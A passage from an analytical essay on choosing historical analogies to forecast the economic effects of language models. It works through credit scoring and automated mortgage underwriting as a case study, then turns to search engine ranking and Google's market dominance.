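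The time since introduction should match too. A study of Denmark's labor market found minimal effects from AI through early 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Economists who believe in a "productivity J-curve" would expect this, since firms first have to invest in reorganising their work. The Danish result is therefore weak evidence about effects after five years.

#### Same adopter and rules

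A program that works where the people it teaches make the relevant decisions can fail where others make them. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a nutrition project combined feeding and health measures with teaching mothers to feed their children better. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators attributed half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programs, as Cartwright (2012) recounts. In 1995 the Bank began a similar project in Bangladesh, copying the design "with little effort" to adapt it, according to *Warranting the use of causal claims* (2012), and the results were disappointing. In many Bangladeshi households, husbands bought the food and mothers-in-law shared it out, so teaching the mothers had less effect.

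Laws and professional rules can also keep a person involved in a task that a machine could mostly do. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate how much of each of 18,796 work tasks an AI agent could take over. Weighting by employment in 146 countries, they estimate that 35.2% of working time goes to tasks that people could hand over at least in part, but only 2.5% to tasks they could hand over completely. One of the four barriers they record is accountability, meaning that a law, licence or liability rule requires a person to do the task or sign for it. For example, an LLM can speed up a radiology report, but a licensed radiologist has to read the images and sign the report. A past system that operated without such a rule would be a poor guide to how LLMs will affect employment in radiology, but it could still be a good guide to their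 effect on drafting advertisements.

#### Same range of use

A machine built for one task can be adopted only where that task is done. If users can easily redirect a machine to other tasks, they will also try it on work its developers never planned for, and a forecast based on its original purpose will be too low. A telephone company couldn't have used its mechanical exchanges to run its payroll. An LLM user can switch tasks by writing a different instruction, although connecting the model to a company's records may still take months.

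The types of task matter as well as the number. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana, 2025) analysed four million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, matched to standard descriptions of work tasks. Use was highest in creative and complex tasks and lowest in routine ones, whereas earlier automation mostly took over routine work. This suggests that the history of routine office software is only a partial match for language models. The evidence isn't strong, because no single feature of a task had a correlation with use above about 0.17. As Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, companies may also automate routine tasks by connecting software directly to a model, which wouldn't appear in chat records.

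Use was also concentrated, with 5% of tasks accounting for 59% of conversations. People may therefore use a general system mostly for a few tasks at first, so the history of a narrow technology may predict the system's early years better than its later ones.

#### Same error conditions

How much harm a mistake does and how hard it is to catch are separate conditions, and both affect whether anyone hands over a task. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the choice by adding the effort of checking the machine's work to the expected effort of redoing it. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and the machine gets it wrong one time in five. If a worker can find every error in 10 minutes, handing the task over takes 22 minutes on average (10 for checking and an average of 12 for redoing). If checking takes 50 minutes at the same error rate, the average is 62 minutes, and the worker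 might as well do the task by hand.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that errors people miss also do harm, which may be small in a routine information task and much larger in a medical, financial or legal decision. Some LLM errors are easy to miss. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even the strongest models it tested had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content by the end, through errors that were rare but severe and gave no warning. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but a past system that stopped or sounded an alarm when it failed would still be a poor comparison for this kind of work.

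Managers seem to take such differences into account. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, randomly assigning them to consider either standardised tasks or tasks that required professional judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who considered the judgement tasks were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also rated human oversight as more important, but only by 0.15 points.

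Because the assignment was random, the experiment is good evidence that the type of task affects what managers say they would do. It can't separate the effects of costly errors, slow checking and doubts about AI's ability, since the complex tasks differed in all three. Rost and Stephany measured stated willingness, so their results would only partly transfer to a forecast of actual hiring.

#### Same feedback

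A system's effects can change over time as developers improve it by some measure and as the people affected respond to it. If a company adjusts its system to increase the minutes that people spend with it, the system's effects on attention will probably grow, even if the company never intended that. Developers tune LLMs partly on people's ratings of answers and partly on whether the model completes a task, and these goals may have different side effects. A past system tuned to another measure, such as profit per trade, may have had side effects unlike those of either goal.

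A relation that held at first can also stop holding because people respond to the technology. Employers who use an LLM to screen job applications soon receive applications that other LLMs have written to pass the screening. Data from the first month would then be a poor guide to the second year. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, the technology has changed $z$. Telephone callers had no reason to write or speak differently to suit a mechanical exchange, so we can't learn about such responses from the history of switching.

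#### Similar pace of improvement

Many forecasts of automation have failed because the technology changed during the forecast period. In 2013 Frey and Osborne published an influential estimate of which jobs computers could take over. They assumed that programmers would have to write rules for every contingency, a limit that machine learning soon removed. Economists then began to describe AI as "prediction machines", shortly before systems that generate text and images became important. Erdil (2025) gives these examples in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, along with a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do. The table omitted programming, mathematics, image generation, question answering and reading comprehension.

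A fixed level of ability can greatly change a forecast. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's rough reconstruction, LLMs could affect about 20% of tasks, automating 23% of those would be worth the cost, and a 15% cost saving on them would raise productivity there by 17.6%:

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 17.6\% \approx 0.8\%$$

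If better models doubled both the first and the second number, the result would be about 3.2%, four times as high.

Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do to some extent. A mismatch in pace therefore matters most in forecasts about work LLMs can't yet do, and less in a two-year forecast about a task like drafting letters. Some people argue that accelerating progress in AI makes every past case irrelevant. Whether they are right depends on how well past cases have predicted the effects of LLMs so far.

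### The selection rule

The six tests apply only to cases the forecaster has already collected, and a biased collection can pass all of them. The selection rule is to include every case that fits a written description, regardless of how it turned out. Telephone operators and weavers are famous partly because of what happened to their jobs, so a list of famous cases breaks this rule.

A sample of deployments can also be biased even when nobody selected them by their results. Opower, which runs a program encouraging households to save energy, tested it in randomised trials at 111 sites across the United States, covering 8.6 million households. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the effect at the other 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. Electricity companies in more environmentalist areas had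 adopted the program earlier, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies had also started with the households that used the most energy.

The reweighting formula can fail even with good data. The first ten sites had randomised trials and data on some 512,000 households, far better evidence than most histories of automation can offer, yet adjusting for the differences between households didn't correct the predictions. An adjustment can only account for characteristics that someone has measured, as a post on the World Bank's blog notes. A history that covers only the first adopters will probably overstate the benefits for everyone else, so the forecaster should include late adopters, or at least record how early each adopter was.

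### Tuning the tests to reach an answer

A forecaster who expects LLMs to have little effect on jobs can dismiss the telephone exchanges because they did only one task, and then overlook the same mismatch in a more reassuring case. Six tests with three marks each give forecasters many opportunities to apply the criteria selectively. They can greatly reduce this risk by writing down the tests, the marks and the way of combining them before looking up any outcomes.

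It also helps to have one person judge the similarity and another calculate the forecast. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list analogies for eight conflicts, rate how similar each analogy was, and match its outcome to the possible outcomes of the conflict being forecast. An administrator then worked out the forecast from their answers. These forecasts were right 46% of the time. Experts working without the procedure were right 32% of the time, which was little better than chance. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one. The test covered only eight conflicts, none about the spread of a technology, and it doesn't show which part of the procedure helped.

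Scoring a case before looking at its outcome works less well for famous cases. Forecasters already know what happened to telephone operators, for example, so they can't score that case blind. One partial remedy is to have a second person score the case from a description of its conditions that leaves out the technology's name. Another is to publish the scores, so that critics can change one and see how much the forecast changes.

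### Running out of cases

Applied strictly enough, however, the six tests would exclude every case except LLMs. In *Multitudinous outside views*, the forecaster David Manheim considers a similar problem in predicting how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. One possible reference class is North Korean men, and another is Kim's family, including a brother who died at 46 and a grandfather who reached 82. Dictators of small countries seem more similar to him. Dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear program seem more similar still, but Kim is the only one.

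Forecasters of company sales face the same trade-off. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) warns that a class of extremely similar companies may be too small to be informative. Whether a stricter class is better depends on how much the looser class is off because its conditions differ. Suppose outcomes vary between cases with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of four very similar cases then has a typical error of 10 points ($20/\sqrt{4}$), while the average of a hundred looser cases has a typical error of 2 points. If different conditions put the looser class off by another 5 points, its total error is about 5.4 points ($\sqrt{2^2 + 5^2}$), which is still lower than 10. If they put it off by 15 points, its total error is about 15, and the four similar cases are better.

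Weighting lets a forecaster count a case in part instead of admitting it fully or excluding it. The forecaster could score a match as 1, a partial match as ½ and a mismatch as 0, and use the average over the six tests as the case's weight. Suppose employment fell by 30% in a case with four matches, one partial match and one mismatch, which gives it a weight of 0.75. In another case, with one match, one partial match and four mismatches, employment grew by 10%, and the weight is 0.25. The weighted forecast is a fall of 20%, whereas a plain average would give a fall of 10%. A mismatch on the same-outcome test must reduce the whole weight to zero, because a history that doesn't record the outcome provides no figure to average.

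Counting the other tests equally is arbitrary. Error conditions probably matter more for whether hospitals adopt a system than for how many minutes teenagers spend with it. Manheim considers weights better than nothing but expects forecasters to do better in difficult fields by combining reference classes with an understanding of causes. This is a good reason to give a test more weight when there is evidence that its condition affects the outcome, as there is from the German experiment.

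A case with a low weight can still be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and energy. Critics often reject this comparison because AI has many more uses. Hatz argues that we can learn from working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right for designing policies, but it doesn't give a forecaster a base rate.

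The forecaster should also report how far the classes disagree. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), Kahneman similarly recommended picking more than one class, looking at the statistics for all of them, and thinking further if they conflict. In the example above, reporting only a fall of 20% is much less informative than also reporting that the cases range from a fall of 30% to a rise of 10%. Close agreement can mislead too, if every case has the same mismatch. Ten slowly improving machines might all have spread over about thirty years, but that would be weak evidence of how fast a machine that improves every few months will spread. The forecaster should therefore report both the range and any test that all the cases failed.

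## Credit scoring

Credit scoring uses the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay a loan. Lenders have relied on it for more than sixty years, in a strictly regulated field with unusually good data. Some researchers cite such systems as evidence that LLMs will spread slowly. The history of credit scoring supports that forecast for some uses of LLMs and is nearly irrelevant to others.

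### The spread of scoring

Fair Isaac, founded in 1956, was selling credit scoring systems to American lenders by the end of the decade. At the time, a loan officer normally read each application and decided whether the applicant seemed reliable. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 made these judgments riskier for lenders by banning discrimination by sex and marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, age and other grounds, and entitled rejected applicants to a reason. The Federal Reserve's rules under the act let a statistically sound scoring system use an applicant's age in ways that a loan officer could not. Regulation therefore probably encouraged lenders to automate.

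In 1989 Fair Isaac introduced a general-purpose score, calculated from credit bureaus' files, that any lender could buy. Mortgage lending changed more slowly. When a wave of refinancing began in 1992, most underwriters, who decide whether a loan meets the lender's standards, still worked by hand. *Automated Underwriting*, by Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), reports that borrowers struggled to get a lender on the phone and that loans took two months on average to close. Gates, Waldron and Zorn all worked for Freddie Mac, which, like Fannie Mae, is a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. Both companies released automated underwriting systems in 1995.

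*Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) traces how lenders adopted Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's automated underwriting systems. An approval from Freddie Mac's system cost about $400 in late 1995, and neither company accepted approvals from the other's system. In the first half of 1997, lenders put less than a quarter of eligible loans through either one. Lenders had needed to hire large numbers of underwriters in earlier refinancing booms, but when another boom came in 1998, many turned to the software instead. Use levelled off at just over 60% in 2001, and in 2023 lenders still used the two systems for about two-thirds of new mortgages.

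Scoring therefore took about forty years to reach most mortgages, counting from Fair Isaac's first systems, or about six, counting from Freddie Mac's release. The forty-year figure includes decades in which hardly anyone sold a scoring system for mortgages. The six-year figure is probably the better guide for a regulated decision that already has an LLM product on the market, although few industries have two dominant buyers promoting the software.

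### How a scorecard works

The lender first labels its past loans as repaid or defaulted. It has to decide what counts as default, which might mean 90 days without a payment or 180. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict default from facts about the borrowers. If $p$ is the probability of default, an invented lender might get

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.00 + 1.39\,x_1 + 0.69\,x_2 - 0.69\,x_3$$

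Here $x_1$ is 1 if the applicant has recently missed a payment, $x_2$ is 1 if the applicant has used more than half of their credit card limit, and $x_3$ is 1 if their oldest account is more than five years old. Otherwise each is 0. The left side is the log-odds of default. Adding 0.69 to it doubles the odds, and adding 1.39 quadruples them.

To turn this into points, the lender might set 600 points to mean odds of 20 to 1 in favour of repayment (log-odds of default of −3.00) and add 20 points each time those odds double. Every applicant then starts with 600 points, loses 40 for a missed payment, loses 20 for heavy card use and gains 20 for an old account. Someone with a missed payment and an old account scores 580, which means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of repayment, or a 9% chance of default.

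Suppose the lender earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $3,000 on a default. It breaks even at repayment odds of 10 to 1, so it sets the cut-off at 580 and this applicant narrowly qualifies. If the same person also used credit cards heavily, they would score 560 and be refused.

A lender that uses credit scores assumes that new applicants will behave as earlier ones did. Rona-Tas (2020) points out in *Predicting the Future* that the lender also has no repayment data on the people it refused, so it can't tell how many of them would have repaid. Lenders can also override the score, but Longhofer warns in *Mortgage Scoring and the Myth of Overrides* that these subjective decisions may bring prejudice back in.

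### Measured effects on lending

*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studies a company that lent to used-car buyers with low incomes or poor credit. Fewer than 40% of its loans were repaid in full. Before June 2001, staff at each dealership asked applicants about their finances, often without recording the answers, and required everyone to put down at least $600. After the company adopted credit scoring, the riskiest applicants had to put down as much as $1,500, while safer ones could borrow more for a better car.

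Einav and colleagues compared the year 2000 with the year after the adoption of credit scoring and found that profits rose by about $1,000 per loan, on an average loan of around $9,000. Screening out high-risk borrowers and lending more to low-risk ones contributed similar amounts to the increase. The study had no comparison group, and the economy slowed between the two periods. However, adjusting for local unemployment and house prices made little difference, and profits rose at every dealership.

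*The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, published in 2013, concludes that scoring narrowed the large gaps in profit between dealerships, which suggests that the formula replaced some of the judgement of good local managers. The 2009 draft reported little evidence that the gaps had narrowed. Since the same researchers reached both conclusions about the same company, neither is strong evidence on whether scoring replaces human skill.

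Gates, Perry and Zorn directly compared human underwriters with software, and Gates and colleagues reprint their results. Freddie Mac had bought nearly 1,000 loans from an affordable housing program, all originally underwritten by hand. The researchers ran these loans through Freddie Mac's 1995 system and checked which borrowers later fell 90 days behind.

| System's rating | Underwriters' rating | Share of loans | Delinquency rate (average = 1) |
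|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |

With the rows combined, loans the underwriters had rated "accept" were delinquent at 1.03 times the average rate and loans they had rated "caution" at 0.96 times, so their ratings were no better than chance. Loans the software had rated "accept" were delinquent at 0.21 times the average rate, and loans it had rated "caution" at 1.63 times.

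The 2000 version accepted 87% of the same loans, compared with 45% for the 1995 version and 52% for the underwriters. However, Freddie Mac was selling the system, and its staff ran the comparison. The sample included only loans that a lender had made, so it left out applicants whom people had turned down. Underwriters may also have done better on more ordinary mortgages.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could separate the effect of better rules from that of faster processing by comparing lenders that used Freddie Mac's system with those that used Fannie Mae's. Freddie Mac's system used new statistical rules from the start, while the first version of Fannie Mae's mostly automated the old manual guidelines. Lenders tended to choose the system of the company they already sold loans to, which makes the two groups reasonably comparable. Among lenders that chose Freddie Mac's, the share of loans worth more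 than 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 22%. House prices rose by 1.8% over three years for each additional standard deviation of exposure to these lenders.

Automated underwriting made processing only a little faster. Loans from early adopters of Freddie Mac's system closed 3.6 days sooner than those of similar lenders. A 1995 forecast focused on time savings would have missed the technology's main effects. House prices in different places also began to move more closely together, because many lenders applied the same rules and received the same updates. Something similar could happen if many institutions hand decisions to a few LLMs.

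### Unequal treatment

A better model does not necessarily help the groups that lenders have served badly. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares logistic regression with machine learning for predicting default on US mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simple model of the credit market that used these predictions, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

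They attribute this mainly to the flexibility of machine learning, and less to its ability to infer a borrower's race from other facts. For instance, if risk rises steeply at very low incomes, a linear regression will understate it there. A flexible model corrects the error, so the poorest applicants look riskier than before.

*Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) reported a more hopeful result. For young, low-income and minority borrowers, its machine-learning model was more accurate than a widely used credit score and improved their standing. Fuster and colleagues compared two methods on the same mortgage data, while Albanesi and Vamossy compared a new model with a commercial product, which may have other weaknesses besides its method.

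Changing the model may also matter less than getting better data. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that scores are less reliable for under-served groups mostly because their credit files contain little information. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) found that observable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in mortgage denials. Automated systems that did not use race were also less likely to approve minority applicants. If a lender replaced its scorecard with an LLM but kept the same records, much of the gap in approvals would probably remain, even if applicants with the same record got the same decision.

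### Adaptation to the score

Some borrowers try to raise their credit scores by opening store credit cards they don't need or avoiding credit inquiries, neither of which makes them better able to repay. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes such behaviour as extremely common.

Lenders adapt too, and their behaviour may have done more damage. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys et al., 2010) examined subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) that lenders had sold to investors. A rule of thumb made these loans easier to sell if the borrower's credit score was 620 or more. Borrowers just above 620 should have been slightly safer than those just below, but their loans defaulted around 10–25% more often. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had screened these borrowers less carefully because investors would bear the losses.

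Bubb and Kaufman (2014) dispute this. They argue that lenders themselves used 620 as a cut-off for closer screening, following guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that defaults also jumped at 620 among loans that were no easier to sell above that score. Under either explanation, a credit score meant to measure risk also affected how carefully lenders screened borrowers.

A credit scoring model that was accurate when it was built can become inaccurate if lenders stop collecting information that the score leaves out. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score, and a loan officer notices that 30 of them are about to lose their jobs. The officer lends to the other 70, and 5% of them default. If the lender can sell every loan to investors who see only the score, it may stop asking about jobs and lend to all 100. If 20% of the additional 30 borrowers default, the overall default rate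 rises from 5% to 9.5%, although the scores have not changed.

In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, they increasingly based interest rates only on the information they reported to investors. A default model fitted to the early years then predicted too few defaults in the later ones, especially for borrowers whose unreported circumstances mattered most. Bhidé (2017) argues that lenders can sell loans on a large scale partly because they limit the information they use, which would mean that the market for these loans both encouraged credit scoring and made it less reliable.

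### Underwriters' and loan officers' jobs

There is much less evidence on employment. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, started building its own system in 1991 to handle more loans per employee, after what its developers called a "serious shortage of qualified underwriters". ALTA's *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002) describes a Fannie Mae study of lenders that found savings of about $1,300 per loan and notable productivity gains among some lenders' staff. But neither Countrywide's developers nor the Fannie Mae study measured how many underwriters or loan officers kept their jobs.

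Acceptance rates roughly indicate how much manual work the software could remove. Gates and colleagues ran one set of applications from 2002 through several versions of Freddie Mac's system. Among low- and moderate-income households, the 1995 version accepted 52% and the 2002 version 83%. For other households, acceptance rose from 70% to 90%. If underwriters review only the applications that the system doesn't accept, reviews fall from 48 to 17 per hundred in the first group and from 30 to 10 in the second. That is a drop of about two-thirds in both groups, so applications would have to roughly triple to keep the same number of underwriters busy.

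Refinancing booms can multiply loan applications for a year or two before applications fall again. A forecaster who compared two badly chosen years could therefore conclude that credit scoring had created or destroyed jobs. Many lenders have kept people in the process. The finance researcher Khoei notes that some lenders automate a large share of their decisions while others still depend mainly on human underwriters.

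### The inventory of predictive systems

The argument for slow diffusion relies on a wider set of systems that includes credit scoring. Wang and colleagues, including Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, searched 387 articles, papers, datasets and other sources for cases of "predictive optimization", their term for machine learning that predicts something about a person's future in order to make a decision about them. They listed 47 uses and examined eight in detail, including a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, one that flags families for child-welfare investigations, and the automated lender Upstart.

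Narayanan and Kapoor later drew on this inventory in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They report that most of the roughly 50 uses still rely on decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression on a few hand-picked inputs. More complex methods are rare, and none of the uses appear to involve transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. Narayanan and Kapoor see safety as a major reason, since complex models are harder to test, and they predict that AI will continue to spread slowly in tasks with serious consequences.

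The inventory is weaker evidence than it appears. Wang and colleagues don't give a count by type of model, so readers can't check how many of the 47 applications use regression. An application could also qualify if a dataset existed for it or an academic paper had proposed it, even if no institution had adopted it. Wang and colleagues therefore call the 47 "potential" applications in the paper, but they call them real-world applications in their summary, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*.

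Institutions may also have kept regression for reasons other than safety. According to Wang and colleagues, Fair Isaac tried more complex models, found them only slightly more accurate, and stayed with regression because people could interpret it. They also cite a study in which a simple model with two inputs predicted rearrest nearly as well as a commercial tool with 137. They think no method predicts people's lives very accurately. If so, institutions had little to gain from switching, and their reluctance is poor evidence about tasks where LLMs offer a large improvement, such as drafting a contract.

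Software can spread faster than evidence about its safety, even when the stakes are high. In 2017 the healthcare software company Epic released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it over the next five years, although an outside study in 2021 found it much less accurate than Epic had claimed.

The narrower forecast that institutions will be slow to let LLMs replace regression in regulated decisions about individuals still seems sound. Regression is cheap, institutions can explain it to a court, and an LLM may not predict repayment much better. The inventory can't support a forecast about tools that people choose to use, because applicants don't choose to have a credit score. But a bank employee can use an LLM to summarise a file long before the bank considers replacing its scorecard.

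### LLMs in lending

LLMs have started to affect lending from the applicant's side. In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024) used 231,144 loan requests posted on the American lending site Prosper in 2007 and 2008, when borrowers described in their own words why they needed money. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the descriptions, and trained models on lenders' decisions to estimate who would then get a loan.

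ChatGPT made the descriptions in loan applications more alike, and so less useful for predicting who would repay. If lenders had gone on judging applications as before, approval rates would have risen by up to 6.5 percentage points for some groups of borrowers. The rate at which lenders approved bad loans would have risen by 8.3 points, more than doubling, and their return on investment would have fallen from 23.9% to 14.5%. Once the simulated lenders adapted, mostly by relying more on financial data, the return recovered to 20.6%, about two-thirds of the drop.

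These simulations use old data, and Prosper no longer uses such descriptions. Still, they illustrate how LLMs could strengthen the case for conventional scoring, because a repayment record is harder to improve with an LLM than a written description is.

Bowen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, gave several LLMs real loan applications with the applicant's race and credit score changed at random. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. A scorecard without race as an input would score such applicants the same, though it can still treat groups differently through other inputs. The tests used models from 2024 or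 earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed, but a lender would have to repeat the test for each new model.

### Marks on the six tests

Because the history fits some uses of LLMs much better than others, it needs two sets of marks.

| Test | LLMs in regulated decisions about individuals | LLMs that people take up themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome | Match: records cover lenders' take-up and gaps in approval | Mismatch: applicants don't choose to use a score |
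| Same adopter and rules | Match: regulated institutions decide | Mismatch: individuals decide, usually without a regulator |
| Same range of use | Partial match: an institution can limit an LLM to one decision, but can also redirect it cheaply | Mismatch: users switch tasks at will |
| Same error conditions | Partial match: wrongful refusals stay hidden in both, but LLMs can also invent facts | Partial match: some mistakes stay hidden, while users notice others at once |
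| Same feedback | Partial match: applicants adapt to both, but developers don't tune LLMs mainly to predict repayment | Mismatch: developers tune LLMs partly to users' ratings |
| Similar pace of improvement | Mismatch: scorecards changed slowly | Mismatch: scorecards changed slowly |

Weighted as before, the first column gets 0.58 and the second gets zero, because its outcome doesn't match.

The history of credit scoring can inform forecasts of how institutions will take up LLMs that make or recommend regulated decisions about individuals, and of unequal treatment in those decisions. It can't supply a base rate for employment until someone separates the effect of scoring on underwriters' jobs from that of the refinancing cycle. It doesn't supply one for market concentration either. In the 1990s, American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* reported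 that the software was helping small lenders compete, but also that many people expected it to spur consolidation. The finding that house prices moved more closely together is a reason to watch for institutions that share a model, but it doesn't show how often one system's mistake will set off another's.

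## Search ranking

Search engines are a closer parallel than credit scoring to LLMs that people adopt on their own. Individuals chose to use search engines, paid nothing, and rarely needed permission from an employer or a regulator. Some LLM products now also search the web. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT was handling a fifth as many searches as Google, not counting requests it answered without looking anything up online. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, note that the report gave no source for the Google figure. The European Commission had already designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" in August.

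### How a search engine orders pages

A search engine first crawls the web with a program that fetches a page, collects the links on it, and fetches the pages they lead to. The engine then builds an index, which lists the pages that contain each word, like the index of a book. When someone types "tram timetable", the engine looks up both words and keeps the pages that appear in both lists. There may be millions of them, so the engine needs a way to put the useful ones first.

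Early engines relied heavily on how often the words appeared on a page. In 1998 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, introduced PageRank, which treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that themselves score highly. The score of page $i$ is

$$PR(i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{j \to i}\frac{PR(j)}{L(j)}$$

$N$ is the number of pages, the sum covers every page $j$ that links to $i$, and $L(j)$ is the number of links on page $j$. The constant $d$ is usually 0.85. The score equals the share of time a reader would spend on the page if they followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page.

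Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. With $d$ at 0.85, the scores have to satisfy

$$A = 0.05 + 0.85\,C \qquad B = 0.05 + 0.425\,A \qquad C = 0.05 + 0.425\,A + 0.85\,B$$

The engine starts each page with a score of one third and recalculates until the scores stop changing, at about 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores nearly twice as high because its link comes from C, which has the highest score and links to no other page.

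Search engines later also learned from clicks. If many people skip the first two results and click the third, a ranking model can treat that page as the better answer to the query and adjust the weight it gives to each feature of a page. But clicks are biased, because people favour whatever is at the top. *An engine not a camera* (2024) studied this by rearranging results on Google and comparing how often users clicked on each position. A model that doesn't correct for position will tend to reinforce its earlier ranking.

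### From many engines to one

In the late 1990s, people could choose among search engines such as AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos. Vaheesan (2026) recounts in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google won users with a clean page and better results, and made its money from advertisements tied to search terms. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of online American adults who used a search engine on a typical day rose from 30% in 2004 to 59% in 2012.

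The market became concentrated at the same time. *Monopoly Power on the Web*, a 2001 paper, put the combined share of the four largest engines at 58% and the sum of squared shares at 1,183, which counted as moderately concentrated under US merger guidelines. By 2009 Google handled about 80% of American queries. It now has about 90% of the world market, which alone adds 8,100 to the sum of squares.

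In August 2024 the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. Google had paid Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others to make it the exclusive default search engine on their devices and browsers, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. In September 2025 Mehta barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but let it keep paying for default placement. One of his reasons was that AI products had begun to threaten Google's position. Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government, considers the remedies far too weak.

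Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding and argues that it competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Forecasters can therefore use the history of how search became concentrated, but not yet the court's response, which the appeals could change.

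### Why users stay with Google

Google has long argued that people use it because it is better and that competition is "only a click away". Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested this on 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google. The researchers randomly assigned them to different treatments and recorded their searches with a browser extension.

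One group had to choose a default search engine and received help setting it up. Only 1.2% of its Google users switched to Microsoft's Bing, so the effort of switching was not what kept them with Google. The researchers offered another group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, after which they could choose freely. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% accepted, and 33% of those stayed with Bing afterwards. About 19% of those offered $10 therefore switched, sixteen times the share in the first group. Two-thirds of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected.

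Another group was offered $10 to change their default for two days, with no reminder to change it back. Two months later, those who accepted still made 46% of their searches on Bing. Among the people still using it, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate remedies. A choice screen in Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise it by 39 points but leave each user $73 a year worse off, because many strongly prefer Google. Making Bing the default for a while and then asking people to choose would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users almost no worse off. Sharing Google's data would have little effect. They estimate from Bing's logs that Google's data would raise the rate at which Bing users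 click on a result from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they consider this part of the analysis more speculative.

The experiment is strong evidence about desktop search, but it left out phones, where switching may be harder. Its participants were also richer and better educated than average. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

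For LLMs, the effect of a default depends largely on how many people have tried more than one chatbot. A preinstalled chatbot could keep users who would prefer a rival they have never tried, as Google's search engine did. People who already use two or three chatbots know the alternatives, so a default should affect them less.

### Biased rankings and undecided voters

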